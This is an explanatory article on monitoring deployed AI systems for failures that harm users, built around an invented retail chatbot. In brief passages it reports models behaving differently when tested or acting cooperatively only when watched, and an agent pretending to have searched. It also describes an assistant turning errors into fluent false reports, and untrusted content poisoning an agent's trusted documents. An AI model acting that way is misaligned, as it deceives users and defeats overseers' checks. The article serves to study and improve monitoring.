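# Monitoring deployed AI systems for failures that affect users

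## What user-related monitoring is and the concepts it needs

User-related monitoring means observing an AI system in use to find cases where it fails its users. Engineers who monitor ordinary software check whether the servers respond, how quickly and at what cost, and security teams look for attackers and misuse. User-related monitoring checks whether people got what they needed from the system, which they may not have even if it passed all those other checks.

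In this invented example, a retailer's support assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, handles 100,000 conversations a day. A customer asks whether she can return a coat she bought in the sale. The retailer offers only store credit for sale items, and only within 14 days, but the assistant politely tells her that she has 60 days to return the coat for a refund. She closes the chat window. Every technical indicator is normal. The reply took under two seconds, no component raised an error, and the dashboard counts the conversation as resolved without a human agent. The customer learns the real rule when she tries to return the coat at the shop in the fifth week.

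This is a user-related reliability failure, which occurs when a deployed system does not do what its user needed, whether or not any component reports an error. It is also an invisible failure, meaning that the user gives no overt sign afterward that anything went wrong. The customer believed the answer, so she had no reason to complain.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, documents a real case of the same kind. In November 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund. He later emailed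 a screenshot of the conversation as evidence. Three days after that email, on February 8, 2023, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue for an update. Nearly three months had passed since the wrong answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

### What a system records, and what it leaves out

Software engineers already have a definition of reliability that covers failures in a service that is up and running. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to a widely used open standard for instrumenting software, defines reliability as whether a service does what its users expect. Its example is a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them.

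*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation. Monitoring is any measurement from then on, continuous or not, so it includes both a live dashboard and an employee reading fifty transcripts a month.

Monitoring relies on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself and its use. Telemetry includes metrics, which are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. It also includes logs, which are timestamped messages from individual components. A log often doesn't show which customer's request it belongs to. A trace avoids this problem by linking the records of every step taken to serve one request or agent task, with one entry, called a span, for each operation. For the coat question, the trace might hold one span for the search through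 the shop's policy documents, one for the model's reply and one for the filter that checked the reply for offensive language. An engineer reading the trace might find that the search had fetched last Christmas's extended returns policy. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that teams running such a system have to assess the search and the writing separately to tell whether a poor answer came from missing documents, irrelevant ones or a misreading of good ones.

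But nobody has a reason to open that trace, because nothing in it marks the answer as wrong. To find the error, someone needs ground truth, a trusted record of whether an answer was right or a task was done. Here it would be a check against the current returns policy by a person who knows it, or the refused return five weeks later, which the shop records in its till system and not in the assistant's logs. Ground truth about deployed systems often arrives late or costs too much to collect, and sometimes it is never available.

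Since no team can read 100,000 conversations a day, many use an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another system's output. This scales well and costs little, but the judge needs access to the facts. Without the current returns policy, it can judge little except a reply's fluency, so it might approve the fluent reply about the coat.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

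A sensible retailer tests the assistant before launch, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a test checks only a sample of its possible answers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the assistant gets the sale-item question wrong once in 200 attempts and that 400 customers ask it each day. A tester who asks it ten times will see no error about 95% of the time, yet about two customers a day will get the wrong rule.

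Customers also make requests that no tester thought of, and they use the answers in circumstances that no test reproduces. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where systems that scored well on standard tests did not prove useful in practice. These cases don't show how common the problem is. The parts around the model also keep changing. If the retailer shortens its returns period in March and nobody updates the document index, an answer that passed in February is wrong in April, even though no one has changed the model.

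Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder.

The most informative attempt to improve testing before release is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and after release the team ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for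 a conventional set of deliberately difficult prompts.

That is a large improvement, but some forecasts were still far off. In one misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations after the release of GPT-5.4, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live system, which engineers can reduce. Other limits are harder to remove. A replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Use also changes with the seasons, world events and new tools. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions during that time make the comparison less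 clear. A forecast can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. The method also grades only a single reply, but whether a customer gets what they need may not be clear until the end of the conversation, or until they have been to the shop.

### The NIST catalogue of monitoring problems

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, gives the broadest account of the obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The team began with a draft list of categories and 23 papers, later expanded to 87. In April and May 2025 it held three virtual workshops, one each for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded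 the sessions, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

The result is six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the invented retailer.

| Category | Guiding question | What the retailer might measure (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refund answers that match the current policy |
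| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delays and failed calls on each group of servers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether customers got an answer to the question they meant, and how far they trusted it |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract other customers' data |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether answers respect consumer law on returns |
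| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose refunds more often than others |

The document acknowledges that its categories overlap, and the coat example falls under three of them. The wrong rule is a functionality issue, the customer's belief in it is a human factors issue, and the split of the evidence between two systems that do not share records is an operational issue.

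Human factors is where the list of problems is longest. Rao and colleagues separate gaps, meaning areas that researchers have under-explored, from barriers, meaning known obstacles. Under human factors they list five gaps:

- Researchers know too little about feedback loops, in which people adapt to a system and their reactions in turn change it.
- Records of use reveal little about user intent (what someone was trying to achieve) or user perception (what they believe about the answer and the system). Even Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its models, cannot establish for certain what a user intended by a request.
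- Operators have a poor grasp of how people's behaviour changes as they go on using a system.
- They often do not know who the users are, and a child or a doctor changes the stakes.
- They make too little of the telemetry they already hold.

The barrier in this category is the burden of feedback. One participant warned that people will ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people will answer them. In the operations category, the main barrier is fragmented logging. When a system runs across many separate components, its operators struggle to collect the records and work out what happened. Barriers in the functionality category include missing ground truth and the lack of agreed baselines, which are the normal levels against which a team could judge a change.

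Some of these entries have stronger evidence than others. The one on unused telemetry rests on a single quoted remark, while several technical papers support the one on fragmented logs. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. The NIST team cautiously interprets this as a sign that human factors is under-researched. That seems reasonable, though the number of remarks on a topic also depends on who attended the workshop.

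NIST AI 800-4 catalogues problems but prescribes no method. It names the documentation of challenges as its main contribution and describes best practice as nascent. For example, it describes the difficulty of inferring intent and of joining logs, with references, but gives no procedure for either. The wider literature offers many procedures but few tests of them. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled trials, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, the review found mostly vendors' claims and other non-academic material.

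### Precision, recall and the base rate

Any method that flags failures makes two kinds of mistake, and a few terms help distinguish them. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 refund conversations, and the assistant stated the wrong policy in 20 of them. The base rate of failure, the share of all conversations that actually failed, is 2%. An LLM judge reads all 1,000.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
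|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right policy | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the judge catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. A false alarm is a sound conversation that the judge flags. It flags 49 of the 980 sound conversations, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Human reviewers therefore receive about three false alarms for every real failure, even though the judge's error rates are respectable, because real failures are rare. At a base rate of 20%, the same judge would have a precision of 80%.

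The raw share of flagged conversations is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. The judge flagged 6.5%, more than three times the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation, which for failures reads:

flagged share = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If failures doubled to 4%, the flagged share would rise only from 6.5% to 8%. It would rise by the same amount if the assistant did not change but the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.5%, so someone watching only the flagged share could not tell which had happened.

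If both error rates are known, the base rate can be calculated from the flagged share: base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate), which here gives 1.5% ÷ 75%, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a batch of human-labelled cases that the judge has also assessed. Because failures are rare, reading a thousand conversations by hand would yield only about 20 failures from which to estimate recall.

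Measured recall can be far below 80%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's ordering agent, set up for a Singapore coffee brand, on program-generated test conversations. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic pass-or-fail check had caught two. With so small a sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check passed every conversation. Correction cannot help in that case, because the formula divides by zero when recall and the false-alarm rate are both zero, and a flagged share of 0% is compatible with any base rate. The LLM judge had recorded many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules,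 and did not use the notes.

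## How it differs from security monitoring

A retailer that launches a support assistant probably already has a security team monitoring its systems. That team stores logs for months or years and has people on call at night. Using the same logs and people to find the assistant's wrong answers about refunds would save money, but security logs leave out most of the evidence needed.

### What security logs contain

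Security telemetry mostly records access and change, such as who logged in and from where, which permissions an account has, what traffic crossed the network and which commands ran on which machine. Software compares these records with known attack patterns and with each account's usual behaviour. Public services also flag abuse, such as an account sending thousands of messages an hour. Defenders use this data to establish whether anyone entered a system or acted there without permission, and how far they got.

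The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), produced with partners in eight other countries, lists what a log entry should contain where applicable. The list includes an accurate timestamp, a device identifier, a session number, the network addresses at both ends, a status code, the response time, the user's ID and the command that ran. It has no field for what a reply said or whether it was true. The guidance also ranks 16 sources of logs in a company network, partly by how likely attackers are to target them. User application logs, where a chatbot's conversations would naturally be recorded, rank eleventh.

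Security telemetry for AI products has a similar emphasis. Microsoft's security tools record who started an interaction with an AI system, when, and which resources it involved, according to the company's *Reconstructing AI activity in investigations*.

A wrong answer fits the usual definition of an event, which the Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* quotes from NIST as "any observable occurrence in a system or network". Security teams don't look for wrong answers like the false reply about the coat, because they don't help them find an intruder.

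The table compares the two kinds of monitoring in their typical form.

| | Security monitoring | User-related monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | An outside attacker, a dishonest insider or an abusive user | Usually nobody on purpose: a model error, a stale document, a bad update |
| What counts as an event | A login, a change of permissions, a command, a match with a known attack | An answer or task that left a user without what they needed |
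| One event or a rate | One confirmed intrusion is enough | Mostly a rate, compared with a baseline |
| Where ground truth comes from | Forensic work on logs, files and accounts | The correct policy, human review, later outcomes such as a refused return |
| Who owns the alert | The security team, often with lawyers | The team that runs the assistant, with whoever maintains its documents |
| Response | Investigate, then block and contain | Repair or roll back, then tell the customers who got wrong answers |

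The difference between single events and rates affects alerts the most. It is an emergency if even one stranger gets a copy of the customer database, whereas a wrong answer may be part of the assistant's normal error rate. In the invented figures used earlier, about two customers a day get the wrong rule on sale items, so a jump to 40 would mean something has changed. Security teams also count failed logins, though, and Air Canada ended up before a tribunal over a single wrong answer.

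Ownership is less settled than the table suggests. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability.

### One conversation, read twice

Suppose the retailer kept everything it knows about the coat conversation in one record, though in practice the information is spread across several systems. The values are invented.

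| Field | Value | Use to a security analyst | Use to a reliability reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May, 14:02:11 | Places the visit in a sequence of events | Shows which returns policy applied |
| Account and login | Usual account, one successful login | Essential | Only for contacting the customer later |
| Network address and device | Home connection, known phone | Essential | None |
| Status and response time | Success, 1.8 seconds | Can reveal automated probing | Shows only that a reply went out |
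| Data opened | Returns documents, no other customer's records | Essential | Shows where the answer came from |
| Document version | Last Christmas's extended policy | Only if someone tampered with it | Essential |
| Model version | The current release | Seldom needed | Essential for tracing an error to an update |
| Text of question and reply | "60 days for a refund" | Checked for abuse or hidden instructions | Essential |
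| Later outcome | Shop refuses the return on 14 June | None | Essential |

The security analyst sees that the customer logged in once, from her usual phone, and that the assistant didn't open anyone else's data. Her message contains no hidden instructions to the model. The analyst correctly closes the case because there was no attack.

The reliability reviewer does not need the login, the address or the device. The reviewer compares the reply with the policy that applied on 12 May, sees that the reply is wrong and traces it to the Christmas policy. The reviewer can then use that document's version number to find every other conversation that used it, so the retailer knows which customers to contact. Without the text, the document version and the later refusal, the reviewer would see only a successful request that took 1.8 seconds.

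### Gray failure and differential observability

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in cloud computing, drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Components there often failed only partly. A network switch might drop some data at random, or a disk might become erratic without stopping. Fault-tolerant software can detect when a component has stopped responding and switch to a spare, but it keeps sending work to one that is half-broken. The researchers called this gray failure and wrote, based on their own experience rather than a published count, that it was behind most cloud incidents.

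The definition of gray failure depends on differential observability, which means that two parties get different impressions of the same system's health. The observer is the part of the system that checks for failures so that repairs can start. An app is a program, a person or another system that relies on the service. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

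In one kind of Azure incident, a fault such as a driver bug disrupted the external network connection of virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. The failure-detection software kept receiving their heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running, because these travelled through a program on the same physical host and not over the faulty connection. Repair began only after a user reported the problem.

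A small fault of this kind can affect nearly everyone. Suppose each request to a service needs answers from *m* servers, and each exchange passes through one of *n* switches chosen at random. The chance that a request uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With four switches and 20 servers, that is more than 99%. One faulty switch can therefore slow almost every request while the network's routing software still treats that switch as working.

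Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases. Here the retailer's customer is the app and its dashboard is the observer.

| | Dashboard shows no problem | Dashboard shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sees no problem | Healthy, or a hidden minor fault | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| Customer sees a problem | Gray failure | Recognised failure, such as a crash |

The coat conversation doesn't fit this scheme well. On the day of the chat, the customer notices no problem and the dashboard shows none, which puts the conversation in the same cell as a good one. It becomes a gray failure only in the fifth week, when the shop refuses the return and the dashboard still counts the chat as resolved. Gray failures in the cloud also tend to get worse until they cause a crash that the observer detects, as when a faulty program slowly uses up a machine's memory, whereas a stale returns policy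 never crashes anything.

The Azure researchers thought it impractical to remove the difference in observations completely, because a cloud provider can't track how every customer's software uses its systems. They recommended checking several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat, pooling observations from many components, and sending test traffic that approximates what users experience. The retailer could run a program that asks the assistant about sale items every hour and compares the reply with the current policy. This would catch the stale document, but only if someone had included that question.

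With AI agents, a person reading the output may detect failures better than automated checks do. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In every incident, the system was failing for a period while all automated indicators stayed green, despite 4,286 unit tests. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, even though the language model had sometimes turned an error message into a fluent, false report. But Wu designed and operated the system, and so had a good idea of what the output should look like, unlike a shopper who has never read a store's returns policy. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, adds an automated observer that examines the output daily.

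### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a definition that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem, so it can cover cases like the coat. A measurement shows evaluation blindness toward a class of failure if the system is failing, the measurement's value is indistinguishable from its normal values, and no other signal reveals the discrepancy. Blindness therefore depends on which measurements a team has deployed, and adding one can remove it.

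Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the necessary check. The coat error is incidental because the retailer has the correct policy and could compare replies with it. Blindness is structural if no calculation on the available signals could distinguish the failure from normal operation. Suppose a customer who wants a larger size asks how to return a coat, gets a correct answer and leaves. Her conversation could match, word for word, that of someone who wanted a refund. To detect the failure, the retailer would have to collect a new kind of evidence, perhaps by asking her.

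Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company reports and the press to see how often monitoring misses real failures. In 19 of them (53%), which Bajaj calls silent, no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, compared with eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures, a class that includes leaked personal data and invented legal citations.

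The 53% is a poor estimate of how often this happens in an ordinary deployment. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator are usually severe, and a fault that an alert catches within ten minutes seldom gets that far, which probably inflates the silent share. The sample also excludes failures that nobody has discovered, which biases the share in the opposite direction. We can't tell from the data which bias is larger.

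The labels raise further doubts because Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents they both labelled, but only about the type of failure. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The paper is also inconsistent about which class of failure is always silent, giving operational failures in its abstract and evaluation failures in its tables. Its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999 and has little in common with a modern AI assistant. Because Bajaj's silent incidents include some that users complained about, the figure doesn't measure how many failures are invisible in the sense that users give no sign of them.

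### When an attack and a fault look alike

In September 2012, Google's transport team emailed staff that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed. So many people opened the internal password manager that it stopped responding, and then its backup failed in the same way. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the announcement as entirely innocent. On a traffic graph, though, the surge could have looked much like a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers deliberately overload a service.

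An attack can also look like normal operation. Microsoft's security blog describes a case in which untrusted outside content enters the material that an AI agent treats as trusted. Uptime, response times and error rates stay normal, so they may not reveal the compromise and give investigators little help in reconstructing it. If the outside content were a forged returns policy, the retailer's customers would get the same wrong answer as they do from the stale policy. To tell the two apart, someone has to check both the document's edit history, which a security team would normally examine, and the replies based on it, which a reliability reviewer would read.

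Customer feedback can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that 300 people in one evening mark correct refusals of a refund as unhelpful. They may dislike the policy, or the assistant may have begun to explain it badly. Or a group of resellers may hope that the retailer will use the ratings to retrain the assistant to be more generous. Reading the replies would help to check whether the assistant explains the policy well, while account ages and network addresses might reveal a coordinated group.

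Security monitoring can also cover problems that involve no outside attacker. Rao and colleagues include deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself in this category, including the possibility that a model acts cooperatively only when it is being watched. If users receive worse service as a result, this is also a reliability problem.

### One system or two

These ambiguous cases are a good reason for the security and product teams to share one system. If they keep separate records, each has only part of the evidence about a forged policy. Huang and colleagues saw the consequences in Azure, where teams responsible for different subsystems blamed each other for incidents because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

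A joint system also avoids paying twice for the same data. In their 2026 conference talk *How security incidents are different... and how they're exactly the same*, de Vesine and Randazzo estimate that security logs can make up as much as 10–20% of an organisation's data. The speakers, a reliability engineer and a security responder who had worked together at the software company Datadog, recommend collecting each piece of data once and using a common process for both kinds of incident. Google already uses one framework for outages and security incidents, so that the teams handling them can work together under stress. In its guidance on observability for AI systems, Microsoft promises that the same programme will make attacks easier to reconstruct and improve quality, though Microsoft sells tools for this purpose.

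The strongest reason for having two systems is that outages and break-ins call for different first responses. When a change causes an outage, a Google engineer may reverse it immediately and investigate afterward. In a suspected break-in, the team keeps its response secret and investigates fully before trying to fix anything, because an attacker who notices may go quiet or start destroying data.

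De Vesine and Randazzo explain that a company restricts communication about a breach to people who need to know, partly to reduce the risk of having to hand over documents in a lawsuit. After an outage, by contrast, the company would ideally send customers a first message within 10 to 15 minutes. If the retailer treated every wrong refund answer as a security incident, the customers who most need a correction might never receive one.

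Keeping the two kinds of monitoring partly separate also helps protect privacy. A security analyst needs to know who the customer is but can often work without reading the conversation, while a reviewer looking for failures needs to read the conversation but seldom needs the customer's name. If both teams can see everything in a shared database, each has access to more personal information than its job requires.

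None of these sources compares a joint system with separate ones, and the incident procedures from Google and Datadog come mainly from conventional software. Still, most arguments for a joint system concern data and coordination, while most arguments for separate systems concern access and the first response. The retailer could therefore collect its logs once, give each team different access rights, and use one procedure for managing incidents. Each team would keep its own alert rules.

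The retailer would also need a rule for doubtful cases. Before replacing the returns document, for example, an employee could save a copy and check who last edited the original. If an unknown account made the change, the security team would take over. Sending refund questions to human staff in the meantime would protect customers but might warn the attacker, so the retailer should decide beforehand which risk it would rather take.

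## Choosing the failures to look for

The retailer's dashboard already shows numbers such as response times, satisfaction ratings and the share of conversations that end without a human agent, but none of them would have revealed the false answer about the coat. The share that end without a human agent might even rise if the assistant began promising refunds to everybody.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon tested whether satisfaction ratings show if an AI agent has succeeded. They had agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. A program then checked, mostly from the final state of the database, whether each agent had done what the customer needed. Three people who did not know the results read and rated 150 of the conversations. Of the 40 they rated satisfactory, 23 (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%),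 so a good rating did not predict success. Real customers, who have something at stake, might judge differently from these raters. But counting completed conversations would have worked no better, because 96.5% of the 1,485 failures in a larger set from the same study ended normally.

The retailer should therefore list the failures first and then work out what evidence each would leave. For a false promise of a refund, it could use the returns policy to count how many refund replies contradict it, and the till records to count how many returns the shop later refuses. If the retailer started from satisfaction ratings instead, it would be unlikely to think of checking the till records.

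Each entry in the list needs five things. The first is the user's goal, in terms the customer would recognise, such as "find out whether I can get my money back for this coat" rather than "handle returns query". The second is the failure, described precisely enough that two reviewers would agree on whether it happened. Reviewers can check "states a refund or a deadline that the current policy does not allow", but "poor answer" is too vague. The third is the harm to the customer and whether anyone can undo it. The fourth is the affected group, meaning the people who meet the failure more often or suffer more from it. The fifth is the tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate the retailer will accept before it has to act.

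### The parts of reliability

Two assistants that each answer 90% of questions correctly can fail in very different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (meaning only the severity of errors).

Consistency is whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers ran each task five times and took the share of successes, *p*. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 when the system succeeds half the time and 1 when the result never varies. An assistant with a 90% chance of getting any question right has a long-run consistency of 0.64. An assistant that gets the same nine questions in ten right every time, and the tenth wrong every time,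 has a consistency of 1. An engineer can find and repair the second assistant's fault much more easily. But a high score doesn't mean the answers are correct, since an assistant that reads an outdated returns policy and gives every customer the same wrong rule also scores 1.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1, so an assistant that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. They caused faults in the agents' tools, altered data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the faults and new formats well, but their robustness to rewording varied widely. The retailer's list should therefore include the assistant giving different rules to customers who ask to "return" a coat and those who ask to "send back" a coat.

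Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. It has two components, calibration and discrimination. An assistant that claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. The retailer needs discrimination to decide which conversations to pass to a human agent. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general ones.

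The severity score is 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity), where each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An assistant that commits a medium-severity violation in 2% of conversations scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a highest-severity violation in 1%. Because an average can hide rare, severe violations, the researchers leave severity out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit.

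They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. The newest models broke far fewer rules in customer service, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. The evidence is limited, since there were only 26 customer-service tasks and a language model judged the violations, but it gives the retailer a reason to put errors about money near the top of its list.

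### Setting tolerable rates

Bajaj proposes that legal, compliance, product and technical staff agree on a failure budget for each use of an AI system before anyone chooses a model. The budget is 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as granting credit, 5 for customer-facing services, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as a half.

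The order of work is sensible, but the numbers need care. Bajaj says they reflect regulated practice but doesn't derive them from it, and the paper's worked example contains an error. In the example, a credit system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. Together they count as five weighted failures, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which uses 5% of the budget, but the paper reports 50% and a warning.

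A single budget would also be far too loose for the retailer. At 5 per 1,000, an assistant with 100,000 conversations a day could have 500 weighted failures daily, enough for 166 critical ones. The retailer would do better to set a separate rate for each task, based on the harm a failure could do. Rabanser and colleagues add that requirements should be stricter for more autonomous systems, since no one checks a support chatbot's answer before the customer sees it.

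Suppose the retailer decides to tolerate errors in any one task that cost its customers up to $100 in total per 1,000 conversations. Dividing $100 by the average harm of one failure, in dollars, gives the tolerable number of failures per 1,000 conversations. All figures in the table are invented.

| Customer's goal | Failure | Harm | Group most affected | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn when a parcel will come (20,000 conversations a day) | Gives the wrong day | A wasted wait or a second enquiry, about $5 | People who take time off work to receive it | 20 per 1,000, or 400 a day |
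| Learn whether a sale item can go back (400 a day) | States a refund or deadline that the policy does not allow | Money lost on an unwanted item, about $50 | People who cannot easily visit a shop to check | 2 per 1,000, or about six a week |
| Learn whether a skin cream contains an allergen (200 a day) | Says it does not when it does | An allergic reaction, possibly severe | People with allergies | 1 in 10,000, or one in 50 days |

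The third rate is a limit set by judgement rather than calculated from the $100, because the retailer cannot sensibly trade an allergic reaction against a sum of money. The assistant already exceeds the limit in the second row, since in the invented figures used earlier it got the sale-item rule wrong once in 200 attempts, or 5 times per 1,000.

The tolerable failure rate for a task also determines how many answers to check. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate is within the limit, the retailer would need to check 150 answers about parcels without finding an error, 1,500 about sale items and 30,000 about allergens. Reaching 30,000 would mean checking every allergen conversation for 150 days. That is too slow a way to show that the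 task is safe, so the retailer should change the task, for instance by having the assistant display the manufacturer's ingredient list instead of answering in its own words.

An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is much higher. Suppose one customer in ten writes in a second language, and the assistant gets the sale-item rule wrong for 11 in 1,000 of these customers and 1 in 1,000 of the others. The overall rate is 2 per 1,000, so the task seems to be within its limit. The retailer should apply the limit to each group separately.

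### Failures that users do not show

A retailer that compiled its list of failures from complaints would include only those that customers noticed and reported. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched 100,000 WildChat conversations for the kinds of failures such a list would miss. WildChat is a public collection of anonymised chats from people who let researchers publish them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

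Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models separately read each conversation and noted signs of quality or trouble, such as a factual error, a repeated request or a user's correction. In a second pass, a model used these notes to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure was visible if the user noticed and responded, for example by correcting the AI or restating the request. It was invisible if the user did neither, and mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others.

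The models classified 62,557 of the conversations as failures. Of these, 12% were visible, 79% invisible and 9% mixed. Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible and mixed failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. The examples are invented.

- In a confidence trap, the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The coat conversation is one.
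- In a silent mismatch, the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask. A customer who wants to exchange a coat gets correct instructions for a refund.
- In a drift, the conversation loses its connection to the user's goal, gradually or at once. A question about a late parcel turns into a description of delivery options for future orders.
- In a death spiral, the user keeps asking or correcting and the AI keeps giving much the same reply.
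- In a contradiction unravel, the AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it, so that a 14-day limit becomes 30 days three messages later.
- In a walkaway, the user stops before getting what they needed and gives no sign of dissatisfaction.
- In a partial recovery, someone spots an error and the AI corrects part of it. The customer gets the right deadline but still believes that she will receive cash.
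- A mystery failure is one in which the user did not reach the goal and none of the other types explains why.

### How far the finding holds

The 79% invisible share depends heavily on conversations in which the user wrote only one message. Among conversations with several user messages, the share was 50%, so invisible failures were as numerous as visible and mixed ones combined. Visible and mixed failures make up 21% of the total, so these longer conversations can account for at most 21 of the 79 percentage points. At least 58 points, or 73% of all invisible failures, therefore come from conversations that ended with the AI's first reply. Those users sent no later message that could show a reaction, and some may have noticed the error immediately. The 50% is a better guide to how often users let a failure pass when they could have reacted in a later message.

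A user who leaves may also be satisfied. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an AI for shopping advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant afterward, and the researchers could not tell whether any of these users bought anything. Even a parting remark can be ambiguous. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) gives the example of "I am done", which suggests annoyance after several failures and contentment after several successes.

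The labels are another source of doubt because they come from models, not users. An earlier version of the study, with a different labelling scheme and a larger sample, found that only 18% of conversations had failed to meet the user's goal, compared with 63% in the later version. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed, at 78%. The estimated failure rate therefore depends greatly on how failure is defined. The invisible share seems steadier, though both versions contain many one-message conversations.

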